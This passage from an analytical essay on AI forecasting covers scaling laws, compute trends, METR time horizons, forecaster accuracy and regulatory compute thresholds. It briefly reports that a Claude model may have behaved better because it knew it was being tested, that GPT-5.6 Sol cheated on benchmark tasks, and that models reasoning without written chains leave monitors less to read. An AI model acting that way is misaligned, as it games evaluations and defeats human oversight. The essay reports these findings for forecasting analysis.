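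Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

$$1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need 100 times the compute, and its predicted loss would be 1.886. The avoidable part of the loss would fall by more than half, but the total would fall by only 4%. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, $e^L$, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. Perplexity would fall from 7.2 to 6.6.

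Nobody can tell from the formula what a model with a perplexity of 6.6 can do that a model with 7.2 can't, and the formula is even less useful for predicting harm. Hoffmann and colleagues had to test Chinchilla to learn that it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. When OpenAI published the losses of its main models in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

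The equation may also fail outside the range of the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement that accounts for overfitting to limited data. The replacement predicted losses better in 16 of 18 tests on runs with more compute or data than those used to fit it.

### From chips to harm

A forecaster who starts with chips and ends with danger needs several conversion rates, and the scaling law supplies only part of one.

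| From | To | What the forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | Training compute | Operations per dollar, and the share of them that goes into one training run |
| Training compute | Effective compute | How much further each operation goes than it did in the base year |
| Effective compute | Capability | What a model can do at a given level of effective compute |
| Capability | Harm | How many people misuse the ability, how often they succeed, how often the model misbehaves by itself, and how much damage follows |

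Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If new methods reach the same loss with half the operations, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The adjustment makes models from different years easier to compare, but it is an estimate. It also depends on the task used to measure it, because a method that halves the compute needed to predict text may reduce the compute needed to write software by a different factor.

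### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 is the best-known projection of this kind. She asked when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report projected capability but didn't estimate harm.

As CeSIA explains, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She estimated how much computation the brain performs, and used that to estimate how much it would take to train a neural network to match it. Since nobody knows what counts as training for a brain, she used six anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the brain's activity from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor counts all the computation in evolutionary history. The others use neural networks and the genome. She weighted the anchors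 and compared them with how much compute developers would be able to buy in each future year.

The estimated chance of transformative AI was just over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Two years later, in 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35%.

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast date yet, but her inputs can be checked against later data. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

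| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold, for hardware performance |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold, after 2025 | About 3-fold, before 2025 |

Cotra's forecast was most clearly wrong about algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would become 512 times more efficient from 2020 to 2026, whereas Cotra's assumption implies a four- to eightfold gain. The estimate is loose, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months, and its data end in 2023. But even halving every 14 months would give a 35-fold gain. At the growth rates Cotra assumed for after 2025, the gap between her figure and 512 equals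 four to six years of progress.

Spending is harder to judge, because her slower growth rate starts only in 2025. The table's threefold figure is 4.2-fold growth in compute divided by 1.35-fold growth in hardware performance, so it also includes longer training runs. Forecasters have also overestimated growth. CeSIA notes that a 2018 OpenAI analysis put the growth of compute too high.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that a breakthrough could change what AI can do regardless of biological benchmarks. He also pointed out that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whenever they are made, and Cotra's median was 35 years away. Her defenders reply that the report offers a "soft upper bound" on the date rather than a prediction. This resembles the argument over whether Fox had predicted 5,000 teenage killers or only said what would follow from current rates.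 Cotra has a better case than Fox because she published a wide range of probabilities. But a 50% chance by 2055 is still a forecast, and she treated it as one when she revised it.

### More capability from the same compute

Some algorithmic progress comes from simple corrections. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that this correction was equivalent to 1.75 times the compute for small models of 2019 and four times for the largest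 models of 2022.

Capability per operation doesn't always rise, because developers sometimes have other priorities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Hoffmann proportions are best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a small model on far more text than those proportions specify, which wastes some training compute but makes the model cheaper to run.

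By 2026 the compute of a single training run had become a poor guide to what a model could do. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less than that number, which some laws use as a compute threshold. Growth of 4.2-fold a year from Chinchilla's compute in 2022 would have reached 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and Chinchilla wasn't the largest model of its day. A forecaster who extended the trend would have overestimated the compute in most of these models while probably underestimating their abilities. The disclosure allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

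According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to fast algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but he thinks compute still matters. Developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. So a company's total compute may still be informative even when the compute used to train its latest model isn't.

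Reinforcement learning changed the rate at which training compute converts into capability more abruptly than better pretraining had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, which greatly improved their mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and o3 came from this shift. These "reasoning" models also write out long chains of working before they answer, so they do better with more computation per question. None of that computation counts as training compute. The user or the company running the model decides how much of it to buy after training has finished, so two people with the same model can have different capabilities available to them.

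Pretraining loss explains little of the change, as the figures below show. The losses come from OpenAI, and the scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

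Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. In the crime forecasts' terms, almost all of that rise is a rate effect. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

### How fast capability is rising

The research group Epoch AI, which created the index, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis with data back to 2021, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Extending the old pace of about 8 points a year from September 2024 would have given a forecast gain of about 16 points in two years, but the actual gain was about 28.

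The spacing of this index's scale depends on the statistical model behind it, so a point isn't a fixed amount of ability, and dividing points by FLOP would give a number without much meaning. Epoch AI also warns that the speedup may not be general. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and most of the benchmarks that cover a long enough period come from those fields.

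The single frontier line may also be misleading. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company had one speedup when it adopted reasoning training on a large scale, and the frontier followed whichever company was ahead. More speedups may follow if AI agents caused the late-2025 one by helping with research, as others think, but there is less reason to expect another if Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI already had. The data are too sparse to rule out either explanation.

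### The dispute over perplexity

If training compute no longer tracks capability well, forecasters could measure loss directly instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar proposal. He suggests that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on limits that they would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is useful for this because it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

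Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

This shows how continuity bias can mislead AI forecasters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", which fairly described the preceding years. Extrapolating that pace from February to November 2026 would have given an expected fall in loss of less than 0.02, while the new pace implies a fall of about 0.12.

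Extrapolating the new pace would be just as risky. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, some of the acceleration is catching up and won't last. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, researcher Toby Ord's suspicion that the bend is a measurement artefact. The capability index also sped up much less than loss did, so even a correct forecast of loss would have needed a new conversion rate to predict capability.

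Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The same problem arises with Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

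He also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse, for instance by changing the last phase of training or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost companies almost nothing. Hiding a high capability score is harder, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie. Finally, he objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

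Kaplan and Pachocki are not neutral judges, because any such limit would bind their companies. But the figures for o3 come from OpenAI's own losses and are hard to explain away.

An estimate from outside both companies suggests how much progress a loss measure misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. About half of the progress would therefore have continued if perplexity had not changed. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' closed models, or that it would still hold if a cap forced everyone to concentrate on improvements that don't lower perplexity.

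Unlike the teenage homicide rate, which rose and then fell back, capability per operation has mostly risen. One plausible reason is that a better training method remains available once discovered, whereas a drug market can disappear. A projection that held capability per operation constant would have been much too low in nearly any recent year. Cotra's projection let it rise and was still too low. But the speed of the rise can vary widely, and the bends of 2024 and 2026 would each have misled someone who trusted the latest trend.

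### From capability to harm

All this evidence is about what models can do. Harm is another matter, and forecasters know much less about how capability turns into it.

One way to study the link is to measure how much a model helps someone with bad intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates is the model's contribution. The design is sound, but it covers only one factor in the harm rate. If access to a model doubles a novice's chance of completing the steps, the expected number of attacks doubles only if the same number of people try and the police, suppliers and health authorities are no better at stopping them. A projection of attacks based on the experiment alone holds these other factors constant.

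Even measurements of AI capability may not be good enough for these projections. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, wrote in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected.

A more capable model could be less dangerous in some respects. 机器之心 reports on an automated audit that Anthropic ran on four Claude models from the same generation, in which a higher score means more misbehaviour. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the next 3.10, while the two largest scored 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to show signs of knowing that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better because it was being observed. Greater capability could also increase danger in other respects. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks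 without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read.

So the harm rate could rise or fall as capability grows, and nobody has measured it for long. Fox had 19 years of national homicide data, broken down by age. Someone projecting AI-assisted biological attacks has no such data, and therefore no observed rate to hold constant.

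## Trend lines and expert judgement in AI forecasting

Extending past trends has predicted AI capability better than the failed crime forecasts would suggest. Many AI forecasts have now reached their dates, so we can check them against what happened. Some forecasters extended a measured trend, while others relied on their own judgement of what AI would soon be able to do. Some of the worst misses came from people who thought a test was too hard for AI.

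### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a particular type of file, which takes three seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, $t$. For each AI model, the researchers then fitted this formula for the probability of success:

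$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the length of task that the model completes half the time, which Kwa and colleagues call the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish several times faster than people.

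The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029. They noted that the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 would bring this forward to about 2027, but they had only seven leading models from those years.

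The faster pace continued. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave 131 days for the period since 2023. The old set gave 165 days for the same period, so part of the apparent speedup came from the change in tasks rather than from the models.

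*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November, using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

Suppose somebody had extended the original 207-day line from o3's release to the date of that update, 583 days later:

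$$110 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{583/207} \approx 775 \text{ minutes} \approx 13 \text{ hours}$$

A 40-hour week is about three times as long as the 207-day line projected. Fox's lower line for teenage killers also missed by a factor of three, but it was too high. The 207-day line had the right direction and would have reached 40 hours by about October 2027, 11 months late, whereas the number of teenage killers was moving away from Fox's figure.

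Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration still guessed low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Five weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

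A panel of experts did no better that spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the stricter 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

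The trend may still slow down. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute and they could no longer increase it so quickly. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days. The November figure is the same, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then.

### Objections to METR's line

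Many critics object to the choice of tasks. A computer can score METR's tasks, while most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and vague standards of success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

METR's 2026 update to its time horizon plot included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models real work from its own office and found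 that none met the standard it expects of employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of experienced staff, that could account for much of the gap. It is harder to explain in this way why OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, as Naam also found. This slower growth casts doubt on the trend line's slope as well as its height,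 although four months is a short time.

Other critics question the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the relationship between time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This seems right, but it is less of a problem for a forecast that a model will pass 40 hours by a certain date, because that forecast can be proved wrong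 without knowing how much capability an hour represents.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

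The newest points on the trend line have often been the least reliable. Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours couldn't be trusted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it. METR endorsed none of the three resulting estimates of the model's time horizon, which were about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

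The data also can't show in advance when a trend will turn. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens, because the trend hasn't flattened yet and small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The teenage homicide figures available in 1993 likewise showed no sign of the coming fall.

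### When forecasters relied on judgement

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was then 6.9%, and someone had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was as high as 52%. A Google model almost reached that in 2022, scoring 50.3%.

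On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the forecasters expected scores to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but the actual score was 68%. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions, and that he and other experts he spoke to had also guessed too low.

That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, a tournament on threats to humanity's survival with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI later achieved. In the table, QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

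| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters' worst forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' four errors as one large mistake about how fast language models would improve. Multiplying their probabilities for the four outcomes gives about 1 in 30,000, but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes were independent. The superforecasters weren't poor forecasters in general. They did about as well as the experts on the 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics covered in Forecasting Research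 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Their mistake resembles the one in the 1987 crime forecasts. They assumed that AI would improve only modestly, which probably felt cautious, as holding crime rates constant had. But expecting little change is also a forecast, and here it failed as badly as Fox's upper projection, which included no change of direction.

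Later forecasts came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects this was partly because people remarked on how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend.

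Some forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply as AI takes over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), group members Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

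### How far apart forecasters are now

In November 2026 the same group moved its forecasts much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey give dates for different milestones.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
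| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

The different definitions don't explain the gap. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone a substantial chance two decades before the experts' median. The survey's milestone does have extra requirements that might add a few years: the system must be on sale, its cost is capped, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The experts' date assumes that the milestone comes before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Without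 that assumption, their median would be later, perhaps in the late 2050s.

Timing explains some of the disagreement. The panel answered in April and May, before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues were reacting mainly to that estimate, which they convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

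They then projected the new pace in several ways, and most put the automation of AI research in 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

METR's time horizons can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of their earlier method and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

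Forecasters also seem prone to continuity bias. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. Forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. New evidence should change forecasts, but these swings suggest that forecasters may give too much weight to the latest year.

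### Ability and harm

METR's trend line has risen for seven years, but the teenage homicide rate rose for nine before it began to fall, so the age of a trend is a poor reason to trust it. A better reason to expect METR's line to keep rising is that AI companies spend billions of dollars trying to make AI more capable, and they retain most of what they learn. Nobody was trying to raise the homicide rate, and many people were trying to lower it. Efforts to improve AI may also increase harm by making some crimes easier, while police, banks and the AI companies themselves try to prevent those crimes.

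An earlier review of AI forecasts by a researcher at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. This gives some reason to expect AI's effects on the world to lag behind its performance on tests. However, the researcher doubted that every indicator was relevant, since one mainly tracked supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

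A security team that relied on the median Cybench forecast would have underestimated how well AI could hack. Even with a perfect forecast, the team couldn't have worked out from the score how many attacks to expect.

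## Counting dangerous AI models by a compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to pick out the AI models that need watching, because nobody can yet measure how much harm a new model will do. A model that took more than a set number of operations to train gets extra scrutiny, and researchers have forecast how many models will exceed that threshold.

### The lines in the law

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so classes it as a model "with systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's *Article 52* page explains that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that their model doesn't belong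 in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if it is equally capable.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the official text, consolidated to 27 July, shows no change to Article 51. Under that article, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

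California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires transparency and incident reports from developers of "frontier" models, with civil penalties for those who don't comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The enacted text includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

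### Forecasting the count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each line by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and worked in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their own data and another forecaster's 3.4-fold estimate, which they gave three times the weight. They call the weighting subjective.
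2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as before.

In 2023, for example, training took about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and about 90% of it went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. The database has 11 such models, so they averaged about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Both the total and the largest model are bigger in later years. Kumar and Manning didn't know how much of the total the largest training run would take, so they drew its share at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%. They then filled each size range with models until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

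The table gives their median forecasts of how many models will have passed each line, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

As a check, Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. This supports the method less than they suggest, because they had fitted it to the same years. The 2024 count, which Epoch AI put at 24 models, is a better test, although Kumar and Manning used the actual size of that year's largest model as an input.

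A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The central estimate is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Epoch AI started from investment in the largest training run instead of total compute, but both forecasts rely on the same database.

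The growth rate in the first step, 4.1-fold a year, may be a little high. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over two years, that rate multiplies compute by 11, while 4.1-fold a year multiplies it by 17. The comparison isn't exact, because compute in use can grow faster than the stock of chips if companies use a larger share of their chips. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

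### How the count stands

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out, but the list stops in mid-2025. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. These numbers are compatible with the forecast for the end of 2025.

No reliable public count of AI models above a compute threshold exists for 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half the models in a chart from Our World in Data have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The available estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. A model with an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold, or 9 × 10²⁶, which is far above California's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency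 Index* (2025) lists training compute among the topics on which companies disclose least. Fox's forecast of the teenage population was easy to check against later census figures, whereas even the current number of AI models above a threshold is uncertain.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is one hint that the forecast number of models above that threshold may be too high. Kumar and Manning's data end in 2023, before companies began putting so much compute into experiments and reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. If developers get less from very large training runs than they expected, they may do fewer of them.

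It is also unclear what counts as one model and which models the Act covers. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with more training. Kumar and Manning warn that the EU might separately regulate companies that modify someone else's model, which would raise the number, and wouldn't regulate models available only in China, which would lower it. They count only released models, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that companies don't release.

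### Planning a regulator's work

The forecast is most useful to a regulator deciding how many people to hire. The law creates work for every model above the compute threshold, dangerous or not, so the regulator can plan staffing without knowing the harm rate. Similarly, Fox's population figures would have worked quite well for planning school places in 2005, even though his homicide forecast failed.

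Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit stayed that size, the number of new models per staff member would rise from 0.9 in 2026 to 1.3 in 2028. The Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

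The range for 2028 is wide, but even its lower end, 103 models, is more than four times the 2024 figure, so a planner could reasonably act on the forecast. The main complication is that the Commission could raise the threshold, which would remove much of the work.

### From large models to dangerous ones

Kumar and Manning don't claim that 165 models will be dangerous. But because the EU calls this class "models with systemic risk", a careless reader could easily turn their result into a forecast of 165 risky models. That claim requires another number, the share of large models that are dangerous:

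$$\text{dangerous models} = \text{models above the line} \times \text{dangerous share}$$

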